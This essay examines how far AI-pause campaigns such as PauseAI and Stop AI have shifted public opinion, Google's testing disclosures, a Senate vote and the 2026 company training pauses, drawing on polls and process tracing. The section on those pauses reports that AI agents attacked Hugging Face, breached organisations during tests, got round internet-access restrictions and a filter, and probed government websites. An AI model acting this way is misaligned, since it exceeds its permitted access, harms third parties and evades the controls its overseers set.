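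The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power, respectively. Allowing for a few unusable answers, the researcher needs about 4,400 people in each group, or 8,800 altogether. If a third of them ignored a follow-up survey a month later, the experiment would have to start with about 6,600 in each group.

With 500 people in each group, the researcher would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the three-point effect, and would learn very little from a null result about whether protests work. A statistically significant result would also be misleading, because in a study that small the measured difference must be about six points or more to reach significance, roughly double the true effect.

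Surveying the same people before and after they see the report reduces the number of people needed, by about half if their two answers have a correlation of 0.7.

Even a well-designed experiment measures only the effect on people who see the report. Few people would see coverage of a real march, so any change in national support would probably be too small for a survey to detect, as with a Stop AI blockade.

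A natural experiment avoids some of these problems. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Like Wasow's study of the 1968 riots, it compared wetter and drier places. Where the weather was dry, the rallies were larger, support for the movement's positions grew, and Republicans won more votes in the elections 19 months later. It estimates that each extra protester led to more than one extra Republican vote.

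This is some of the best evidence that legal protest can change opinion for more than a few days. But several hundred thousand people attended those rallies, in hundreds of places, and local activists kept organising afterwards. PauseAI's marches have taken place in a few cities, which leaves too little variation to study. Irreplaceable's October walkout offered more, with events in 50 cities and campuses, but if the other crowds were about as small as San Francisco's two dozen, rain could hardly have made a measurable difference.

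A campaign could more easily find out whether people have heard of it than whether it has changed their opinions. Opinion polls about AI don't show how many respondents would recognise PauseAI or Stop AI. A pollster could read out a list of organisations that includes both names and an invented one, such as "Halt AI Now". Some people will claim to recognise the invented name, so if 6% recognised PauseAI and 5% the invented group, PauseAI's true recognition would be about 1%. The same survey could ask which group blocks doors and which holds legal marches, to see how often people confuse PauseAI with Stop AI.

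### Why the trend can't settle it

Small differences between questions can reverse the result of comparing polls from before and after the large marches. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of respondents to a February survey said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC found 64% in September, which suggests that opinion didn't change in seven months. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for practically everybody. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said too quickly, and measured against that figure, concern fell. A poll taken between the two complicates the comparison further, as it found 71% (YouGov, 2026).

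Polls that repeat the same question give a better picture. Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years, and that worry rose 13 points among voters under 30. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

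That last rise equals nearly 30 million American adults. It happened before PauseAI or Stop the AI Race had drawn more than a few dozen people to a street protest in the United States, so personal contact with activists can't explain much of it. Campaigners could have reached more people through podcasts and the news, but so could other people who talk about AI.

Worry about jobs is an obvious rival explanation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey behind Bloomberg's figure, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In May, CBS News (2026) put the share at 65%. In early 2026, 41% of workers told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. New models, data centres and the AI incidents of 2026 also gave people reasons to change their minds.

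The six-country poll illustrates the timing problem. Public First began interviewing within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and finished on the day PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street. Most respondents answered before the protest could influence them, but the warnings that prompted it may have influenced many. Comparing countries doesn't isolate the movement's effect either. Support for a pause was lowest in Germany, which has one of PauseAI's strongest chapters, but that doesn't show that the chapter reduced support.

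Overall opinion can also stay stable while groups move in opposite directions. In YouGov's poll from the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. The pollsters' methods differ, so some of the increase in the gap may be artificial. President Trump's public opposition to a slowdown is a more likely cause than anything PauseAI did. But PauseAI wants support across the political spectrum, so a growing partisan divide could hurt it even if overall support stayed the same.

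### Is concern hidden?

Da Rui and Fournes think many people worry about AI privately but say nothing because they assume their view is unpopular. Once a few speak up, others feel safe to join them, which encourages still more people to speak. They call this a "preference cascade". The idea goes back to the economist Timur Kuran, who used it to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked stable until 1989 and then collapsed within months. Fear should keep fewer people silent about AI, since speaking up usually risks only an awkward conversation, while people under those governments risked their jobs or their freedom.

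The theory holds only if people are worried, underestimate how many others are, and speak up when they learn the true number. The polls support the first condition. To test the second, pollsters would have to ask people to guess what others think, as researchers have done with climate change. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found in 2022 that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but Americans guessed on average that only 37% to 43% did.

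An experiment in Saudi Arabia supports the third part. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported in 2020 that most young married men privately accepted women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose by about nine percentage points. Correcting a false belief about other people's views can therefore change behaviour, at least when the action is easy and private.

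There is much less evidence on AI. Moreira and colleagues found that fear of losing control of AI was common, but their online study didn't test whether participants hid this fear from friends. People may also keep quiet because they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, readily compared AI to the film *Terminator* in an interview for the Associated Press, but said there was nothing he could do about it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, only 5% wanted advanced AI as quickly as possible, yet around half expected companies to develop it quickly and with minimal safeguards.

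These answers sound more like resignation than fear of standing out. Da Rui and Fournes also worry about fatalism. Learning that most neighbours agree may encourage someone who feels alone, but someone who thinks nothing can stop the companies also needs to see protest achieve something.

PauseAI could test both explanations with a cheap survey experiment. It could ask people whether they support a pause, how many others they think do, and whether they believe a pause is possible. It would then tell a random half the true level of support and give everyone the chance to email their representative. If hidden concern is the obstacle, people who guessed too low should send more emails if told the real figure. If fatalism is the obstacle, the information should make little difference to people who think a pause is impossible.

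Which results count as success also depends on how protests are thought to work. If they mainly encourage people to say what they already think, letters and public statements may increase while anonymous polls hardly change. The steady majorities in American polls are equally consistent with this explanation and with the campaign having no effect.

### Does concern simply follow capability?

Other campaigners expect developments in AI to persuade the public more than campaigning does. Joseph Miller compares the growth of PauseAI's British protests to the curve of AI progress, and da Rui and Fournes expect growing awareness and real problems with AI to make their work easier. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see AI as dangerous. However, the opinion surveys they cite are mostly single polls from 2023, such as one in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned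 that AI could cause extinction, and a single poll can't show that concern is rising.

Public concern about AI has not grown in step with its capabilities. Between August 2023 and September 2026, the share of Americans who wanted slower development, or thought it was too fast, stayed between about 60% and 75%. The AI Policy Institute reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even the slower rate implies about a fortyfold increase over the same period. Concern may have stayed in that range partly because so many people were worried from the start, which left less room for an increase.

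More capable models and more campaigning have not reliably made Americans trust companies less on AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. But the 2025 figure followed two years of gradually rising trust, during which models became far more capable and PauseAI held its first protests.

Particular events seem to affect public opinion more than steady progress in AI does. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September, shortly after several prominent warnings from within the industry, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Most people never see a measurement of what AI can do, but many will hear that a researcher has resigned or that an AI system has hacked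 another company.

On this account, the campaigns deserve little credit for changing minds, because opinion would have moved without them, but they could still deserve credit for giving worried people something to do. Without an organisation to join, the hundreds of people who signed up with PauseAI in the week of Coxon's resignation might have continued to worry alone. PauseAI can measure how well it gets people involved without a national poll, by counting how many of those recruits had written to a politician or come to a meeting six months later.

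## Measuring the effect on governments and AI companies

A pollster can question thousands of people about a pause, but Google decided only once who would test Gemini 3 before its release. With a single decision there is nothing to average. Political scientists handle such cases with a method called process tracing, which works much like detective work:

1. **State the outcome.** The researcher writes down exactly what changed, when, and who decided it.
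2. **List the rival causes.** These are all the other things that could have produced the same decision.
3. **Predict the traces.** Each cause should leave different evidence behind, such as an email, a change in wording or a particular order of events.
4. **Look for them.** A missing trace counts too, if the cause would almost certainly have left it.

A trace is useful only if one cause would leave it and the others probably wouldn't. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

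odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the trace if the campaign mattered ÷ chance of the trace if it didn't).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of one to four) that a campaign mattered. Finding an internal memo that is 20 times more likely to exist if the campaign mattered would raise that chance to 83%. A press release that the company would have published either way would leave it at 20%.

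### The letter to Demis Hassabis

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. At the Seoul summit the year before, it had promised to report publicly on its models' risks and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had helped test them. PauseAI's British chapter complained in an open letter to Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and its members emailed their MPs asking them to sign, according to the forum post *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Sixty politicians had signed by publication on 29 August, and the chapter later counted 63. Its director told TIME that other companies seemed to have broken their promises too, but DeepMind was close by. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

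In November Google released Gemini 3 Pro and announced that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute early access. Da Rui and Fournes mention this right after describing the letter, without quite claiming that the letter was the cause.

Early access wasn't among the letter's three demands, as listed by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google met each of the three only in part:

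| Demand | What Google did for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Count a model as deployed once the public can use it | Assessed the risks before the "first external deployment", and published a safety report although it called the release a preview |
| Publish safety reports on a set timeline for every future model | Published a report the same month, but no timeline for later models |
| Name the outside testers and give the exact dates of testing | Named the institute and three companies, but gave no dates |

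The letter's clearest effect came on the day it was published, when Google answered a question about the institute that it had avoided for months. Fortune (2025) had criticised the missing report in April, and Google hadn't answered the magazine's direct questions about the institute, according to a timeline by PauseAI. Later that month Google mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. The letter complained about Google's silence. When TIME asked about the letter in August, a spokesperson named three of the testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and admitted that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. TIME's reporter deserves some of the credit, but PauseAI had offered TIME the story.

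The evidence that the letter led to early access for Gemini 3 is much weaker, and consists mainly of the timing. If there was a 60% chance that Google would have given the institute early access anyway, the timing would raise a 20% belief in the letter's influence to only 29%. Several other causes could explain the access:

- **Google's own practice.** Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a safety summary for a later model, is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter. Willison linked to it that day. Google had therefore already become quicker to publish such documents.
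- **An existing relationship.** UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two years of collaboration, including work on testing frontier models. The two announced a closer research partnership in December 2025, as part of a wider agreement between Google DeepMind (2025) and the British government. Such agreements usually take months to negotiate, so talks were probably under way before Gemini 3 came out.
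- **European rules.** In the summer of 2025 Google agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which expects outside evaluation of the most capable models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to "systemic risk assessment", and "systemic risk" is the term the EU's AI Act uses.

The report's wording is weak evidence of influence from Brussels rather than from PauseAI. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the launch announcement by Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025), doesn't mention the letter, but companies rarely credit their critics, so we can infer little from the omission.

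If OpenAI and xAI, which the letter didn't target, gave the institute earlier access that autumn, a common cause would be more likely. In January 2026 someone in Parliament asked the government about such access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give "a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). PauseAI could still file a freedom of information request for the correspondence between Google and the institute from September to November 2025, though the department might refuse it on the same grounds.

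On present evidence, the letter probably made Google disclose who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it may have helped the institute get early access to Gemini 3. Neither result slowed Google down. It tested Gemini 3 Pro, decided it was safe enough and released it.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. PauseAI and Encode had phoned voters about it, and both could reasonably say they had been on the winning side.

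Pause advocacy groups were among the least powerful opponents of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also objected, as did children's safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep state laws against imitations of their voices. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against the ban in the *New York Times*.

The lopsided result also makes the opposition look firmer than it was. Two days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic of the ban, agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor. She withdrew her support the next day, saying the compromise would let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. After that the ban had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

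Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans for a majority. The phone calls changed the outcome only if they helped win over one of those four or get Blackburn to withdraw, so the 99 votes don't measure the calls' effect. Researchers could look for evidence in a few Republican offices' call logs from the last days of June, and ask staff what they remember callers wanting. Blackburn's stated reasons fit the campaigns by children's groups and musicians better than a warning about superintelligence.

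Comparing states where campaigners phoned many voters with states where they phoned few wouldn't work either, because nearly all the senators voted the same way. It would be better to compare the dates on which senators first publicly opposed the ban, since those varied.

The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A campaign that claims credit for the vote should also say how many of the laws the vote protected are still in force.

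### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies did some of what protesters had wanted for three years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Several decisions followed:

| Decision | What came before it | How it compares with the protesters' demands |
|---|---|---|
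| OpenAI pauses part of the training of its latest models (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face attack | One company, for two weeks |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments (announced 31 August) | Its own models had breached three organisations during tests | One company, for several weeks |
| Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September) | The incidents, the employees' statement of July and Jacob Coxon's resignation | A call for companies to coordinate their pace, but no halt |
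| OpenAI pauses other training and use of its most capable models with tools (late September) | An agent had got round restrictions on internet access | No fixed end, but OpenAI decides when to resume |
| Six companies sign a White House accord (29 September) | Weeks of public warnings by company heads | Internal controls and outside auditors, with no halt and no legal force |

Reports attribute the pauses to incidents. News agencies disagreed about which incident led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, described an agent that had got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Neither agency gave protest as the reason.

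Companies would rather be seen to act out of caution than under pressure, so their explanations for the pauses don't rule out a contribution from protesters. But the order of events supports those explanations. PauseAI had protested outside OpenAI's offices since February 2024 without any visible pause in training. OpenAI then paused within weeks of discovering what its agents had done. The July march in San Francisco took place on the day the attack began, so the timing alone can't rule out its influence. However, the pauses covered the kinds of training and tool use that had gone wrong, while a company giving in to the marchers would more likely have promised to stop if its rivals did.

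Employees' influence is easier to see than PauseAI's. The title of Amodei's essay echoes "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July statement, which he had signed, whereas PauseAI uses the word "pause". The essay appeared within days of Coxon's resignation, which may have influenced its timing or content. Employees also have leverage that marchers lack, since a company can't easily replace the people who build its models.

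Of the protest groups, Stop the AI Race has the best claim to have anticipated Amodei's essay. Michaël Trazzi had been asking company heads for coordinated restraint since his hunger strike in September 2025. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on pace, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic only to the first, and Sam Altman promised to match that. But researchers had discussed coordination between AI companies for years before Trazzi's strike, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Amodei got the idea from him.

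The protesters outside the offices may have had an indirect effect by influencing Coxon or some of the employees who signed the July statement. A researcher could find out by interviewing them and asking what changed their minds, then bringing up the protests only after they had answered. Without such interviews, nobody can tell whether the protests had a small effect or none.

The White House accord is even harder to credit to the movement. It is voluntary, and on the day of the signing Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. It did not satisfy protesters, who were still campaigning in December.

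### What happened in other disputes

Pi and colleagues' study of 43 disputes suggests why a letter about test reports might achieve more than a demand to stop. They sort outcomes into four kinds: compensation for individuals, changes to a particular system, changes to wider policy, and little or no change. They put FLI's 2023 pause letter in the last group and attribute this to its broad demand, to harms that still lay in the future, and to the threat a halt posed to the whole industry's business.

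One of the quickest successes came in 2020, when British students protested against an algorithm that had lowered their exam grades and the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. The harm was obvious, it was clear who had caused it, and a replacement was ready. Pi and colleagues found that strength in one respect can't make up for weakness in another. A large and visible coalition still tends to fail if nobody can enforce its demand, or if the target has no acceptable alternative. This weakens the case for PauseAI's plan to win mainly by growing.

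For cases like the pause letter, Pi and colleagues recommend collecting evidence and winning procedural safeguards first. The Hassabis letter followed this advice, intentionally or not. Google had made a written promise, and publishing a report required little of it.

Their cases also show why campaigners shouldn't claim victory early. In Idaho, disabled people challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace it. The state still hadn't finished in 2026. Companies and agencies often concede something small and then delay the rest, so PauseAI should check every new Gemini release against its three demands, not just Gemini 3.

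The best evidence that protest can move legislators is a study by Madestam and colleagues, which used rainfall to measure the effect of the Tea Party rallies. They counted a place as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch fell on the day of the rallies, and compared rainy places with dry ones where rain had been just as likely. Members of Congress whose districts had larger rallies because of dry weather went on to vote more conservatively. Between about 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the rallies. Stan Veuger, one of the researchers, later estimated that the movement brought Republicans three to six million extra votes in the 2010 House elections, or at least three or four for every person who had rallied.

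Politicians responded to the size of local Tea Party rallies, as PauseAI's theory predicts. But those rallies drew between 0.14% and 0.26% of all Americans. The same share of Britain's population would be about 100,000 to 180,000 people, at least a hundred times the highest estimate for any AI march there. The Tea Party could also threaten Republicans with defeat in primary elections, which no AI group has shown it can do.

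### Does public opinion have any leverage?

Some people in AI safety think that public opinion hardly matters because a few officials will decide what happens to frontier AI. The CeSIA member who commented on da Rui and Fournes' post cited the US administration's 2026 action against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as an example.

The example shows that a government can act against an AI company without a mass movement, but not that a few well-connected safety advocates could have brought the ban about. A funder would need to believe they could to choose them over PauseAI. Neither the commenter nor Fournes, who replied, knew who had asked for the ban, and Fournes could only suggest general motives, such as geopolitics, security and the administration's ideology. The ban also didn't restrain Anthropic for long. The company released an updated model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

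Fournes accepts that changing the mind of a senior decision-maker has more effect than changing the mind of someone lower down. But he argues that the industry has already spent heavily on reaching the same few senior people, so extra effort may achieve more among ordinary legislators and voters, whom fewer groups are trying to organise. This is a reasonable argument about where the next donation should go, but its strength depends on how much ordinary legislators can do. They can pass liability laws, but in the United States a treaty needs a president to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, so a campaign for one has to persuade both the president and senators.

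The CeSIA member said that civil servants give less weight to opinion surveys than legislators do. A co-leader of PauseAI's German chapter agreed that the two groups respond to different things. He saw an opportunity in Germany's new AI security institute, because outsiders could still influence its design. A few people with expertise can do that work without a mass campaign.

Governments might also pause out of self-interest, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, regardless of what their voters want. If a pause ever happens, researchers should look at what ministers read beforehand. Secret assessments of AI incidents would point to self-interest, while polling or letters from constituents would point to public pressure.

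### Could companies capture the result?

Critics of mass campaigning warn that companies could capture whatever regulation a movement wins, as they say happened with the American railway regulator. That case closely resembles PauseAI's situation, because farmers' organisations had campaigned for railway controls before Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Five years later Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to fight the commission. He wrote that it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", and that this supervision was almost entirely nominal.

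The White House accord could serve the same purpose. Worried voters can point to it as evidence of action, but the companies that signed it face no legal penalty for ignoring it. If support for a pause fell after the signing even though the companies had changed little, Olney's strategy would have worked again.

Public anger at the railways continued after his letter, and in 1906 Congress strengthened the commission by letting it set maximum rates, despite the railways' opposition. Decades later the commission had been captured and was protecting the railways and established haulage firms from new competitors. Campaigners had most influence on the commission while they kept paying attention to it.

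PauseAI's precise demand protects it from capture in the case of the accord, because anyone can see that the accord contains no pause. This defence would work less well for a treaty with a real pause but a weak inspectorate, because few volunteers could judge the technical details. They would need help from experts who don't depend on AI companies for money.

Quiet negotiation is also risky, because companies have the most access in private talks and outsiders can't see what the negotiators have given away. The risk of capture is a good reason to watch how rules are written and enforced, but it doesn't justify leaving the rules to people the public can't watch.

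### Industry money

Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, aims to elect candidates who favour light national rules for AI. It reported raising $125 million in 2025, over 200 times what PauseAI had spent in its first three years. The final total is probably higher, because this figure predates the main campaign for the November 2026 midterms.

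The AI industry funds both sides of the debate over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The donation narrows the spending gap for supporters of regulation, but not for supporters of a pause. It also makes an AI company a major funder of the case for regulation.

Political donors clearly get more access to senior officials. In a 2016 field experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local campaigners. When the group disclosed that the campaigners were political donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. A PauseAI volunteer who meets a junior aide is competing for influence with donors who meet the member of Congress.

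Campaigners can answer that money has the most influence when the public isn't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared fights over the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got their way while voters ignored the subject, but lost much of their advantage once it became prominent. The Senate vote of July 2025 fits this pattern, since technology companies lobbied for the ban on state laws and lost after it became a public controversy. If Culpepper is right, a movement doesn't need to match the industry's spending, but it does need to keep enough people interested that politicians would suffer politically for siding with the companies.

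The AI industry can campaign against candidates without mentioning AI in its advertisements. In the 2024 elections, the cryptocurrency industry's political fund, Fairshake, spent heavily to defeat candidates it opposed, and its advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. Politicians could tell that the subject was at stake, but voters who cared about it couldn't. An AI fund that does the same could frighten legislators even where most people want AI to slow down. Campaigners could check for this effect by recording what each candidate says about AI before and after the fund starts spending in their district. They could also tell local voters who paid for the advertisements.
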